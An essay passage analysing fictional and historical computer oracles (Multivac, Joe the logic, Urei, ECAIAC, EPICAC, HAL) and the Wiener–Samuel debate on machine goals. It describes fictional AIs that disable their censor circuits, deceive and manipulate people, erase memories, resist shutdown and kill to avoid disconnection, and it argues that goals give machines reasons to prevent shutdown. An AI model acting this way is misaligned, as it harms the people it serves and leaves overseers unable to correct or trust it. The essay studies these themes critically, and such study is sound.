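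Viewers could check UNIVAC's forecast the next morning against the count of 61 million votes. Nobody can check Multivac this way because its answer is the election result. Even if it chose the wrong president every time, nobody could show it. In 1953 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the US Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final, and the same could be said of Multivac.

Multivac may be very accurate. The father-in-law's account suggests that earlier machines forecast real elections for years and did well, which would have been a good reason to trust them at the time. But voters change, and there has been no new evidence since voting ended. The government could easily get some by holding an ordinary election now and then and comparing the results, though nobody in the story suggests it.

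### What a perfect record can show

Suppose a machine has dealt with thirty crises and never failed. It is possible to work out how much this shows. Let *p* be the chance that the machine fails in any one crisis. The chance that it gets through *n* crises without failing is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of successes would be very unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent, and look for the largest *p* that would still give a perfect record at least 5 per cent of the time:

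(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

For thirty crises the bound is 3/30, or 10 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but thirty successes are too few to establish that. A machine that fails one time in twenty still has about a 21 per cent chance of getting through thirty crises without failing. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 successes in a row, which at one crisis a year would take until roughly the year 5000. Even a 0.1 per cent rate gives nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over a hundred crises, which is not especially safe if a failure means extinction.

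The calculation also makes several generous assumptions. It assumes that:

- the chance of failure is the same in every crisis;
- the crises are independent, so that one success doesn't make another more likely;
- people recognise every failure and record it;
- future crises will resemble past ones.

These assumptions are reasonable for light bulbs, but none of them holds for civilisation-scale crises. A slump, a plague and a nuclear standoff have little in common, so success with the first two is little evidence of success with the third. Crises also share causes. The 48 state forecasts on election night in 1952 were not independent tests, because UNIVAC applied the same early swing to all of them. If that swing was wrong, the forecasts were likely to be wrong together. Some failures go unrecognised because nobody knows what would have happened without the machine's advice. The worst failures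 would also kill the people keeping the record, so any society still able to count its crises must have survived them all.

The World Dick Made, a website about Dick's fiction, summarises "Stand-By" (1963), in which a computer serves as President. Nobody expects the computer to fail, because it never has, but aliens attack and knock it out.

A record is still useful evidence. A computer that sets production targets for thousands of factories every week can build up 3,000 cases very quickly, and people can check most of them. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" had a record of this kind on steel, at least until the small errors that Calvin took to be deliberate. People can also trust something because they understand how it works, as engineers trust a new bridge before anyone has crossed it. But if nobody understands how a machine reaches its answers, people have to rely almost entirely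 on its record.

### The man who did not fit the data

The computers in Philip K. Dick's "The Variable Man" (1953) give odds, and nobody claims that they are always correct. In 2136 an old empire around the star Proxima Centauri has Earth hemmed in, and Security Commissioner Reinhart is waiting for the right moment to attack. On the morning of 7 May the machines put the odds at 21 to 17 against Earth. Reinhart concludes that Earth would lose if it went to war now.

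Then Reinhart's chief weapons scientist, Sherikov, shows him an unfinished bomb that travels faster than light. At first Sherikov cannot say when it will be ready, but he has written down a maximum of ten days as the estimate for the machines. With this estimate included, the odds become 7 to 6 in Earth's favour, and Reinhart orders mobilisation within five minutes.

Earth's chance of winning had risen from 45 to 54 per cent. Reinhart treats the lower figure as certain defeat and the higher one as victory. Margaret Duffe, the President of the Council, sees the mistake. "They tell us our chance of winning," she says. "They don't guarantee anything." Reinhart asks what more anyone could want than a good chance. But odds of 7 to 6 still leave a 46 per cent chance of losing an interstellar war, and that figure depends on when one bomb is finished. The Council votes for war anyway, partly because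 the mobilisation has already begun.

Two days later, historians hurrying to free their equipment for the war accidentally bring a travelling repairman named Thomas Cole forward from 1913. The odds had been 4 to 24 against Earth. When a technician enters Cole's arrival, they change to 79 to 15 in Earth's favour, and then the display goes blank because the machines cannot draw any conclusion from the data about him.

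The blank is the most useful output in the story because it shows that the 7 to 6 odds no longer hold. A careful leader would have stopped to think, but Reinhart has Cole hunted and his cart bombed, hoping to restore the old odds by removing the man who disrupted them.

The World Dick Made recounts that Cole, who can repair anything, fixes the bomb's control unit while Reinhart is still trying to kill him. The bomb fails to explode, and Earth loses the war. But Cole has turned the bomb into a working faster-than-light drive, so humanity can get past the empire after all. Reinhart loses his post, and Sherikov promises to send Cole home.

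The defeat does not prove that the machines were wrong, since a side with a 54 per cent chance often loses. The odds may even have been correct given the data, but the data described a world without Cole. Nobody could have foreseen the problem from the record of earlier forecasts, because none of them had involved such a person. Reinhart's trust was unjustified even before Cole arrived, because he treated a slight advantage as a guarantee.

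### Doubting a machine that is right

Dick's "Holy Quarrel" (1966) is about the danger of believing a computer too little, rather than the danger that a leader will believe one too readily and start a war. According to The World Dick Made, a computer called Genux-B tries to launch a nuclear attack on northern California, and an engineer stops it by jamming a screwdriver into a tape reel. The FBI brings in a repairman, Joseph Stafford, to find out what has gone wrong. The computer's target turns out to be Herb Sousa, who runs a penny gum-ball machine business.

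Stafford and the others feed it more data to find out why. Eventually it replies that Sousa is the devil. They decide it has broken down badly and switch it off. Stafford goes home with a few of Sousa's gum balls, which the group had collected to rule out a threat. By morning the gum balls have multiplied. Within days 15,000 of them are spilling out of his apartment, and when he tries to call the FBI, nobody there can answer the phone.

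Stafford and his colleagues had good reasons to doubt the computer. The target made no sense, the explanation made even less, and a nuclear attack on one's own country can't be undone. Even a long record of correct warnings would hardly have justified obeying this one without checking. They made their mistake later, when they shut the computer down before they had finished checking. If they had kept the gum balls under guard for one night, they would have seen that something was badly wrong.

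The ending only partly vindicates Genux-B. Sousa's gum balls are dangerous, so the computer was right that there was a threat, but the plot doesn't establish that Sousa is the devil or that bombing California would have stopped the gum balls.

Remington Rand's team made a similar mistake in 1952, when it rejected a surprising answer that was largely right. Draper's remedy was to believe the machine next time. But anyone who followed that rule all evening would also have believed the forecast of 270 to 261. Draper blamed that forecast on the team's tampering, while a CBS executive, Sig Mickelson, later blamed it partly on an extra zero in Stevenson's New York figures. Both forecasts came from the same machine, and a viewer could not tell from the printout which to trust.

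### The perfect record of ECAIAC

ECAIAC is the crime computer in Henry Hasse's "We're Friends, Now" (*Amazing Science Fiction Stories*, April 1960). Its name stands for Electronic Analysis Integrator and Computor and plainly echoes ENIAC. The machine is ninety feet long and belongs to a federal police agency in Washington. It has left no case unsolved in twelve years.

This record is weaker than it sounds. A computer that always names a culprit will have no unsolved cases, even if it names the wrong person. Somebody would have to investigate some of the cases independently to count its errors, and detectives no longer do that. The computer's chief operator, Jeff Arnold, credits it with cutting crime by some forty per cent in its first two years, but Raoul Beardsley, who prepares its data, suspects that crime was already falling.

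Beardsley, once a leading homicide inspector in New York, now compiles the coded tapes on each suspect, and his colleagues find him funny. When somebody murders Amos Carmack, ECAIAC's inventor, Beardsley delivers 22 tapes. Three belong to the strongest suspects, including Mandleco, the Minister of Justice. ECAIAC eliminates seven suspects and then explodes.

Mandleco orders everyone to keep quiet, because public confidence will suffer if people learn that the machine is not infallible. This makes the public's evidence even weaker, because if officials hide every breakdown, people will never see one, however many there are.

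Beardsley offers to solve the case by old-fashioned detective work. He bullies the suspects one after another and shows that nearly all of them hated Carmack, then announces that the killer did not hate him. Meanwhile Arnold's crew gets ECAIAC running again. It reports that the solution is "untenable" and refers to "Ellery Sherlock". Everybody takes this for a humiliating failure. Then the machine starts up again, cancels its answer and names Beardsley as the murderer.

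He confesses that he killed Carmack to prove he could investigate as well as any machine. For four or five years he had also been slipping bits of Ellery Queen and Sherlock Holmes stories into the tapes, until ECAIAC could not tell fact from fiction.

So the machine gets the right answer from corrupted data, which a computer that only reasons correctly from its data could not be expected to do. Hasse explains this only with invented jargon about synapses, and has the machine scream as it prints the name. The plot makes ECAIAC look almost always correct but gives no reason to think a real machine could recover this way.

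Arnold finds the planted fiction by rerunning at least three years of old cases, and says that Beardsley had put it into every case that came before him. Those cases are part of ECAIAC's perfect record, but some of the people it named may have been innocent. None of the characters asks about this, and the officials discuss only how to prevent such tampering in future. Beardsley's guilt is the only verdict in the story with independent support, because he confessed.

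At the end a council has to decide whether Beardsley is sane. If he is, the penalty is death. If not, he will undergo a treatment called the Psychic Probe. The council's own psychologist believes he is sane and says the Probe would be worse than death for a sane man. The members cannot agree, so they refer the decision to ECAIAC, declaring that their faith in the machine is undiminished and that its recent "vagaries" will never occur again. ECAIAC's record consists of naming murderers, and nothing in that record shows that it can tell whether a murderer is sane.

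## Asking the right question

The council that consulted ECAIAC at least knew what it wanted to find out. Even a machine whose every answer is true may not help people who don't know what they are looking for. They may ask a question that has no answer because it rests on a false assumption, ask for something other than what they want, or get a true answer that they don't know enough to understand. The machine would still have a perfect record, because none of these failures is an error in its answers.

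### Questions with no answer

*Ask a Foolish Question* (Sheckley, 1953) describes an all-knowing machine, the Answerer, that helps nobody. A vanished race built it to serve less advanced peoples and left it alone on a planet, where it can answer any valid question about the nature of things.

The first visitor, Lek, is big enough to step from star to star. His people have always gathered a substance called purple and piled it into a mound, and none of them knows why. He asks what he is, and the Answerer calls him "a partiality" and "an indication". The description may well be true, but it means nothing to Lek, who takes offence. When he asks about the mound, the Answerer tells him his question has no meaning. Eighteen creatures come next and ask why a nineteenth appears whenever eighteen of them gather, and they learn nothing either.

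The last visitors are human. Morran is a young physicist, and Lingman is an old biologist with a failing heart who has spent his life looking for the machine. Lingman asks what life is, and the Answerer replies that he is using the word for part of something larger, which makes sense only as a whole. Morran asks whether the universe is expanding, and it replies that "expansion" does not apply. Lingman says that if somebody asked him why he was born under Scorpio, he could not answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. He concludes that human physics and biology must be just as far off. He sits down against a wall and apparently dies there, soon after Morran has asked what death is and got no useful reply.

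Sheckley's last line, "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer," is an exaggeration. A tourist who asks the way to the station needs to know only that the town has one. The line is closer to the truth for questions like Lingman's, where the person asking may lack the right concepts, but a good teacher can help even then. Morran imagines a hunter asking a physicist why he can't shoot an arrow into the sun, and Lingman thinks the physicist wouldn't try to explain. But the physicist could say that the sun is too far away and that the arrow falls back to the ground. The hunter would understand that and might then ask a better question.

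The Answerer cannot teach this way because its builders let it answer questions but not sort out confused ones. It considers this an oversight, and it is probably right, since the visitors' ignorance would matter much less if the machine could tell them what to ask instead.

Lingman also has very little evidence for his conclusion that the basic assumptions of human science are all wrong. He reaches it because a white screen in a wall has rejected his questions, and a broken machine that rejected every question would have convinced him just as well. The narrator tells readers that the Answerer is genuine, but Lingman has only the legends that brought him there.

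### Insufficient data

In Asimov's *The Last Question*, people ask Multivac and its successors the same question six times over ten trillion years. The first time is on 21 May 2061, when two of Multivac's attendants, Adell and Lupov, are drinking in its underground chambers. Multivac has just worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight, and Adell says the energy will last forever. Lupov objects that the stars will burn out. They bet five dollars on it, and Adell asks Multivac how anyone could greatly decrease the entropy of the universe. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has turned into forms that can do no work, and physicists hold that the total never falls. Multivac goes silent, then prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER," and by morning the two men have forgotten the incident.

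Later a father named Jerrodd asks his spaceship's computer how to turn the stars back on, because his small daughters are crying about them. It prints the same reply. Two immortal officials ask the Galactic AC, a thousand feet across, when humans have nearly filled the galaxy. Zee Prime, a mind drifting through space far from its body, asks the Universal AC. Man, by now a single merged mind, asks the Cosmic AC, and Man's last mind asks once more before it fuses with the computer. AC goes on comparing all the data it has collected until it learns how to reverse entropy. Since no one is left to tell, it demonstrates the answer and says, "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

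The computer's refusals to answer are better than the answers people give. Lupov insists that nothing will ever build the stars up again. VJ-23X, one of the two officials, says everyone knows that smoke and ash can't turn back into a tree. Both are confident and wrong, and a computer that repeated the best expert opinion would have agreed with them.

Still, refusing to answer does not by itself make a machine a good adviser, as the Answerer shows. It helps only if the machine refuses the questions it would have got wrong. Imagine a computer that would answer 900 questions out of 1,000 correctly. If it declines exactly the other 100, all its answers are correct. If it declines 100 at random, it will get about 810 of the remaining 900 right, which is still 90 per cent, and its refusals will not indicate which questions it would have got wrong.

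Multivac and its successors seem to refuse selectively. They answer nearly every other question, and people can check many of the answers because the power stays on and the spaceships arrive. This record is the main reason to trust the machines. The refusals are a smaller reason, because they suggest that the machines do not make up answers. The refusals are also more useful than the Answerer's replies, because they tell people that data is missing. Man can respond by ordering the Cosmic AC to collect more, and it replies that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years.

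Nobody in "The Last Question" can check whether AC is telling the truth when it says it has too little data to answer. A computer that was hiding the answer could print the same words, and Susan Calvin thinks the Machine hid an answer from Byerley in "The Evitable Conflict." Asimov doesn't rule this out for AC until the end of its story, when no people are left.

The wording is not entirely reliable either. The first three refusals say only that the data are insufficient. The Universal AC adds "as yet", which hints that they will someday be sufficient, but it gives no grounds for this. When Man asks whether the problem might be insoluble, the Cosmic AC replies that no problem is insoluble "in all conceivable circumstances". Conceivable circumstances may never occur, so the reply promises less than it seems to. When AC finally succeeds, it has no data left to collect and only has to finish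 comparing what it already has, so by the last refusal it may have lacked analysis more than data.

People also change the message as they pass it on. Jerrodd tells his daughters that the computer will take care of everything when the time comes, and destroys the strip of film with the real reply. The girls now trust the machine because of an assurance their father invented. The computer does eventually take care of everything, but long after they could benefit. Cooperman remarks in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer* that generations hear the same reply without changing humanity's course. They could have treated it as a warning. The officials know that energy use is growing even faster than the population, which doubles every ten years, but they go back to their report after hearing the reply.

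### What was asked and what was meant

Multivac's attendants wanted what they asked for, but Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was concerned with people who regret getting what they ask for. His example was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a sergeant major brings home from India a talisman that grants three people three wishes each. A friend of his takes it and wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where the friend's son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and the company is offering £200 in consolation. The friend wishes for his son to come back, but when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his third wish to send it away.

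Wiener thought that such tales assume magic to be literal-minded. The paw supplies the £200 through the son's death because nobody told it to spare him. The example is imperfect, because there must be many easier ways to provide £200, and a power that chooses this one seems spiteful. Wiener's bottle factory is a better example because it involves no spite. The owner has it programmed for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until he is bankrupt, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He asked for bottles but wanted a profit, and the two seemed the same until the warehouse filled up.

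Wiener, who had made feedback famous, argued that a fast machine may not give its owner the usual chance to correct a bad instruction after seeing the results, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver reacts. An off switch helps only if people know in time that they should use it. He compared people without that knowledge to a patient whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he gets no information from his legs about their position. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, they must be sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". His gravest case was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules and still destroy the country.

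In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener added that people may not know their own purpose well enough to state it. He wrote that fighting evil is fairly easy when friends and enemies stand in two clear lines. It is much harder when people have to work out each time who is on which side, and harder still when they must rely on an "inexorable machine of which we must ask the right questions in advance" (quoted in Brain Pickings).

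Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* that September. He had a personal stake, since he had written IBM's checkers (draughts) program. Wiener had used such programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control, because after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat their programmers. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the main passages of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, it puts out nothing that someone has not put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

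Samuel is right that the machine needs no will of its own, and right to look for the fault in whoever set its goal. Somebody chose "maximum productivity" for the bottle factory that ruined its owner. But this doesn't answer Wiener, whose argument doesn't require the machine to have a will either. Everything the factory produced followed from its instruction, and it still bankrupted the owner. The danger lies in what Samuel calls subsidiary intentions, the steps that the rules derive from a goal. A person who sets the goal also sets all of these in motion, including steps he would have forbidden if he had thought of them.

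Samuel and Wiener disagree more about what it means to put something into a machine than about machines themselves. Samuel gave his program the rules by which it learned, but he did not choose its particular moves, and he could not have foreseen them all, since the program beat him. His choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion therefore leaves out the ordinary case, in which a program follows its rules to a result that nobody expected. Wiener had already conceded much of Samuel's point. He allowed that people might in principle always come to understand a machine's behaviour, but warned that they might do so too late. He was less careful when he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. That is a claim about power, and it does not follow from the fact that machines take instructions literally.

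Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He thought events had largely refuted Wiener's fears. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but twenty years without a disaster is weak evidence about a machine that runs a nuclear war, since no such war had tested one.

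### Joe answers everybody

Wiener wrote about the purpose "we" desire, as though everyone who used a machine wanted the same thing. In *A Logic Named Joe*, Leinster (1946) had already imagined a machine that gives each person exactly what he means to ask for, with dreadful results for other people.

The story's home machines, called logics, draw on tanks, which are buildings full of recorded facts. Censor circuits block some requests with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service." One logic, which the narrator later names Joe, leaves the factory with a flaw too small for any gauge to detect. Joe wants only to work well, not to harm anyone, so it disables the censor circuits and has every logic in town offer to tell people how to do whatever they want.

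A repairman asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife. The screen shows a question about whether she is blonde or brunette, then a recipe for pea soup with green shoe polish that will kill only a blonde. A drunk learns how to sober up at once and makes a fortune from the formula. A fourteen-year-old boy gets plans for a superb counterfeiting machine. The town has 54 more robberies than usual in the next 24 hours. A researcher gets the solution to an electronics problem his colleagues have worked on for thirty years.

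These answers all work, and most of the people who ask are delighted, but the answers harm others, such as the blonde wives and the banks. Even an innocent question can cause harm. Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator's, asks how to find him, but his logic is not listed under his name. To trace him, Joe starts asking everybody in town who they are, and then turns the idea into a secretarial service that will tell anyone a stranger's age, debts and arrests.

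The technicians try to block the recorded facts about explosives and murder. This might stop someone from looking up a known poison, but it would not have prevented the poisoned soup. No human experiment had shown that the ingredient in shoe polish was poisonous, and Joe worked it out from other facts, most of them presumably harmless. To prevent that, a censor would have to judge each answer by what somebody could do with it, and would sometimes have to block useful answers too. The technicians also can't shut down the tank, because it does the computing for every business and nobody remembers how to manage without it.

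By Monday some of the questions threaten everyone. One man asks how to impose his favourite social system at once, and gets an answer. A group that considers itself superior asks about weapons for taking over. The narrator, who repairs logics, realises that only a logic could have arranged all this. He goes to a pay machine and asks whether a logic could be modified to help with long-term planning beyond the power of human brains. It answers that one could, and that this has happened once, by accident. He asks how to get hold of that logic, and it gives him the address. Joe is as helpful to him as to the counterfeiter, and doesn't ask why he wants to know. He replaces Joe with an ordinary logic and hides Joe in his cellar.

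Leinster's characters have good reason to trust a logic's answers, but few of them consider the danger of everyone else in town having the same answers until their own secrets appear on a neighbour's screen. The narrator learns only part of this lesson, and at the end he wonders whether to switch Joe on again, just long enough to ask how an old man can stay young.

### When asking is the mistake

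In *Answer*, a story less than a page long, Brown (1954) has engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine. Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God, a question that no single computer has been able to answer. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev, who threw the switch to connect it, leaps to turn it off, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

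The wording of Dwar Reyn's question hardly matters, since the machine would presumably have been just as powerful whatever he had asked. Before Dwar Ev threw the switch, he and Dwar Reyn needed to ask what the linked machine would be able to do and whether anyone could turn it off. They could have asked the billions of computers that were still separate.

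## Whether a judge without feelings is a better judge

The two men in Brown's story never asked what their machine might want. Most characters in this fiction would find the question silly, because they assume that an unfeeling machine wants nothing and favours nobody. That assumption combines three separate claims:

- The machine has no feelings. It is never angry, frightened, bored or fond of anyone.
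- It has no interests of its own. Nothing that happens can leave it better or worse off, so it has no stake in its answers.
- It has no goals. There is no state of the world that it works to bring about.

Feelings, interests and goals can exist separately. A company has interests, because a new tax can cost it money, but it feels nothing. A magistrate settling a quarrel between strangers has feelings but no interest in who wins. A thermostat has a goal, such as 20 degrees, but nobody thinks it has feelings. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, observes that in some branches of artificial intelligence a goal is usually just a symbolic description of a state of the world to bring about, a definition that doesn't involve feelings.

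A machine oracle may well have no feelings, but it must have goals. If people ask it how to end a famine, they need it to prefer plans that end the famine to plans that don't. A goal can also give a machine something like an interest. It can't end the famine if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, as Calvin's Machines did.

### Equal weight and no weight

People also praise the machine for being impartial, which means giving everyone's interests equal weight. It is easy to confuse this with being indifferent to those interests.

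Suppose a flood strands 200 people in one village and 50 in another, and there is only one boat. An official whose brother lives in the smaller village sends the boat there. An impartial official counts every life as 1 and sends the boat to the larger village. An indifferent official counts every life as 0 and so has no reason to send the boat to either village.

The impartial official and the indifferent one both treat the brother like a stranger, so both would pass a test for favouritism. When characters point out that a computer has no friends or relations, they show that it won't send the boat to the wrong village for a brother's sake, but not that it will send the boat at all.

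### The argument against emotion

The case for a judge without feelings is that feelings make human judges unfair. An angry judge passes a harsher sentence than a calm one would for the same offence, and a judge who likes the defendant passes a lighter one. Courts already act on part of this argument, since a judge is supposed to step aside when his sister is on trial. A computer has no family to favour, and nobody can flatter or frighten it. In Jones's *Colossus*, the government hands control of its missiles to a computer partly for this reason.

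This is quite a good argument about consistency, but a judge who sentenced every shoplifter to death would also be consistent. To sentence anyone sensibly, a judge has to decide how much a theft matters compared with ten years of somebody's life, and a judge who values nothing can't settle that with any number of facts about shops and prisons. David Hume argued more generally in the eighteenth century that reason alone gives nobody a preference, even between a scratched finger and the destruction of the world. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* similarly describes moral judgement as stepping back from one's inclinations to ask whether an action would be good, and adds that the answer has to matter to the person asking.

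If the machine's designers supply its values, its verdicts depend on people who had tempers and favourites when they wrote those values down. Human feeling still affects the judgement, but at an earlier stage, where fewer people will notice it. A defender of the machine can reply with some force that a committee can take its time and publish its work, while a judge may have a toothache and a full list of cases.

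One could also reply that a machine could value things without having emotions, but the philosopher Martin Peterson would probably disagree. According to Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), he holds that a machine can mimic human decisions but cannot truly make moral choices. Even if he is right, a machine that imitated a fair judge well enough would acquit the same people, so the defendant has less reason than the philosopher to care about the difference.

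### Urei and the thalamus

*The Deadly Thinkers* (Beyer, 1951) imagines a machine, Urei, that claims to care about people although it has no glands. Urei covers almost a square mile, and its attendants think it only answers questions. One of them, the physicist Benton, feels something make him turn a newspaper to page 31. To test the idea, his superior, Dr. Albie, shows Urei the first halves of various articles. Whenever he tries to put down an article about tension between East and West, he unknowingly turns to the rest of it.

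When Benton confronts the machine, it dismisses his fears as "thalamic reactions". Beyer treats the thalamus as the seat of emotion. Benton asks for proof that the machine is harmless, and it says it can't prove good intentions. It adds that loyalty, compassion and ethics are not entirely logical, but "they aren't glandular, either", so it could have them.

Benton decides to destroy Urei. He installs a faulty tube that will stop half the control board for a few minutes, and when the alarm sounds he runs to shut down the atomic pile he thinks powers the building. Urei makes him use the wrong key. The pile has been dead for years, because Urei had technicians build a better power source and then erased their memories of it. Meanwhile, Urei has prevented a war that was days away by manipulating politicians in the Eastern Alliance, who hold new elections in Italy and lift the Iron Curtain.

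Urei insists that it was only protecting itself from bombs. Benton doesn't believe this. He argues that Urei can exist without the building, so it must have stopped the war because it wanted humanity to survive. His argument is weak, because Urei had told him earlier that without the building it would keep only a thousandth of the memories stored there, and it didn't want to lose them. That was reason enough to save the building. Better evidence for his view is that Urei had several chances to kill him or wipe his memory but let him go.

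Urei also has more feeling than it claims. It admits that it lied about having taken information from Benton's mind, because his stubbornness annoyed it. Benton calls this a thalamic reaction, and Urei blames the company it keeps. Beyer plays this for comedy, and the two finally agree that Benton will explain human psychology to the machine in return for the secret of its power source. But a reader who had trusted Urei because it seemed purely rational would no longer have that reason to trust it.

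### The crime missing from the list

Asimov's best-known treatment of the subject is *All the Troubles of the World*, in which everyone confides in a computer called Multivac. Multivac keeps a file on each of four billion people and calculates every morning which of them may commit a crime. Corrections officers then step in. Bernard Gulliman, the new chairman of the Central Board of Corrections, hopes to be the first to complete a one-year term without a murder on Earth. There were eight during his predecessor's term.

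One morning Gulliman's co-ordinator, Ali Othman, leaves a crime off the list he gives him. It is worse than murder, nobody has ever attempted it, and Multivac puts its probability at 12.3 per cent. The suspect is Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore. Othman has him watched and then confined to his house, and the probability rises to 17.3 per cent. Officers arrest him, although the law forbids arresting anyone for a crime he has only planned, and the probability rises to 22.4 per cent. A psychic probe finds no sign of guilt. Nobody will tell Manners what he is supposed to be planning. His elder son, Michael, suggests that it may be something subconscious, because "Multivac doesn't make mistakes."

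Othman finally learns that Manners has a younger son, Ben, who is sixteen. Multivac keeps people's data in their father's file until they get their own at eighteen, and the forecast had been about Ben. By this time Ben has walked out past the guards, who had no orders to stop him. Othman sends every available officer after him, and the probability drops to 19.6 per cent.

Ben has gone to a public Multivac station to ask how he can help his father. The machine prints a long card telling him to take the expressway to Washington, tell the guards he has a message for a Dr. Trumbull, follow a route into the machine's interior, and pull down a small lever when a certain light turns red. He can't see what this has to do with his father, but he trusts Multivac and sets off at a run. Two men seize him just before he reaches the lever. Pulling it would have burned out enough circuits to need a month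 of repairs, and Gulliman believes that even a short breakdown would have brought down the government and the economy.

Othman works out that Multivac arranged all of this. It picked the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages. It accused the father so that the son would come for help. Each precaution raised the probability because it gave Ben more reason to go. (Othman doesn't mention that Multivac had also chosen Ben, out of all the applicants, for a seat at Michael's coming-of-age ceremony. There Ben heard an official say that anyone with a personal problem could bring it to Multivac.)

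Every number Multivac gave was apparently accurate. Othman thinks the plan failed only because Multivac could not disobey its instructions to report the danger and to keep a record of its advice to Ben. The officials misread the numbers because they assumed that a rising probability called for harsher treatment of the same man. Othman expects Multivac to learn to hide things and eventually succeed.

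In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World," Ali Othman thinks the computer Multivac is tired after fifty years of carrying everybody's troubles. To test this, he types a question he believes nobody has ever asked it, "What do you yourself want more than anything else?" Multivac replies on a small card, "I want to die."

### The sibyl in the jar

In an introduction to the story, Asimov explained that he had lengthened and modernized a touching ancient tale about an old sibyl and kept its final line exactly.

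A sibyl was a prophetess, and the most famous lived at Cumae, near Naples. In the *Satyricon*, a first-century Roman novel by Petronius, a rich and ignorant man named Trimalchio tells a guest at his dinner party that he saw her there, hanging in a jar. He says that when boys asked her what she wanted, she answered that she wanted to die. Trimalchio is not a reliable witness, since a moment earlier he garbles the *Odyssey* by saying that the Cyclops put Ulysses' thumb out of joint.

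In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Apollo offers the sibyl a wish. She asks for as many years of life as there are grains in a heap of dust, but forgets to ask to stay young. This is the same kind of mistake as in the monkey's paw and bottle factory examples. Multivac's case is sadder in one way, because it never made a wish. People decided how long it should run and what it should do.

The sibyl also suits Asimov's purpose because she was an oracle. People consulted her about their own futures, and only some idle boys thought to ask about hers.

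### What the card proves

In Asimov's story, the only evidence that Multivac had no interests of its own was that it had never mentioned a wish, and apparently nobody had asked whether it had one.

The card alone would be poor evidence against it, since a faulty machine could print those words. Multivac's conduct is much better evidence. It chooses a family, uses a filing rule, sets the police on an innocent man and guides his son past the guards, all to bring about its own destruction, a goal nobody gave it. It is less certain that Multivac also has feelings, since a machine that felt nothing but had somehow acquired the goal of stopping could have done the same things. Othman's word "tired" is his interpretation, though a natural one.

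How a machine could acquire such a goal is a puzzle. As Dennis explains, a common view is that an agent built to maximise one goal would never choose to change it, but the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous agent could. Asimov says only that Multivac has grown so complicated that it reacts like a living thing. That is enough for a story, though it doesn't show that a real computer would develop in the same way. Within the story, the fact that Multivac was a machine was never a good reason to conclude that it had no wishes.

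Multivac also fails as an impartial judge. It lets Joseph Manners go to prison and risks the livelihood of four billion people to satisfy one wish of its own. But if it really suffers, an impartial person would have to count its suffering along with everyone else's. Gulliman instead asks whether Multivac can be fixed.

### EPICAC and HAL

Vonnegut had told a gentler version eight years earlier in *EPICAC* (1950), published in the magazine *Collier's*. EPICAC is a seven-ton military computer that cost $776,434,927.54 and works more slowly than its designer promised. Engineers clean its contacts a dozen times and replace every tube, without effect. One night its operator, a mathematician who can't persuade his colleague Pat to marry him, sets the dials at random and types a question. The machine asks what the trouble is. After he explains love and poetry, it writes Pat a 280-line poem without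 its usual stammer.

The narrator signs EPICAC's poem as his own, and Pat falls for him. EPICAC has also fallen for Pat and assumes she will marry it. The narrator tells it that women can't love machines because of fate. By morning EPICAC has burned itself out, leaving a message that it doesn't want to be a machine or think about war, and enough anniversary poems for the next 500 years.

EPICAC's feelings don't damage its reasoning. At the height of the quarrel it challenges the operator to multiply 7,887,007 by 4,345,985,879 and then gives the correct seventeen-digit answer. Its feelings affect the work it is willing to do. The generals can't learn this from its answers, which are right, and they look for the cause of the delay in the tubes. Its end also has a more mundane explanation. Vonnegut mentions that EPICAC will destroy itself if anyone gives it a problem with no solution, and the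 operator has just given it one.

Something like that duller explanation fits HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL tells an interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake, then reports a fault in a part that proves to be sound. When the two waking astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. After the survivor, Bowman, shuts HAL down, a recorded message reveals the true purpose of the mission, which HAL had known all along and the two men had not.

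The film leaves the audience to work out the rest, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year explains it. HAL's makers built it to give accurate information, and its superiors ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the men it worked with. The strain of doing both caused its errors, and it turned to murder when threatened with disconnection. HAL may have feelings, since it says it is afraid as Bowman removes its memory, but the murders can be explained without them. A machine that must neither lie to the crew nor tell them the truth can satisfy both orders by killing them, but it would reject that solution if it gave enough weight to their lives.

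### Weizenbaum's objection

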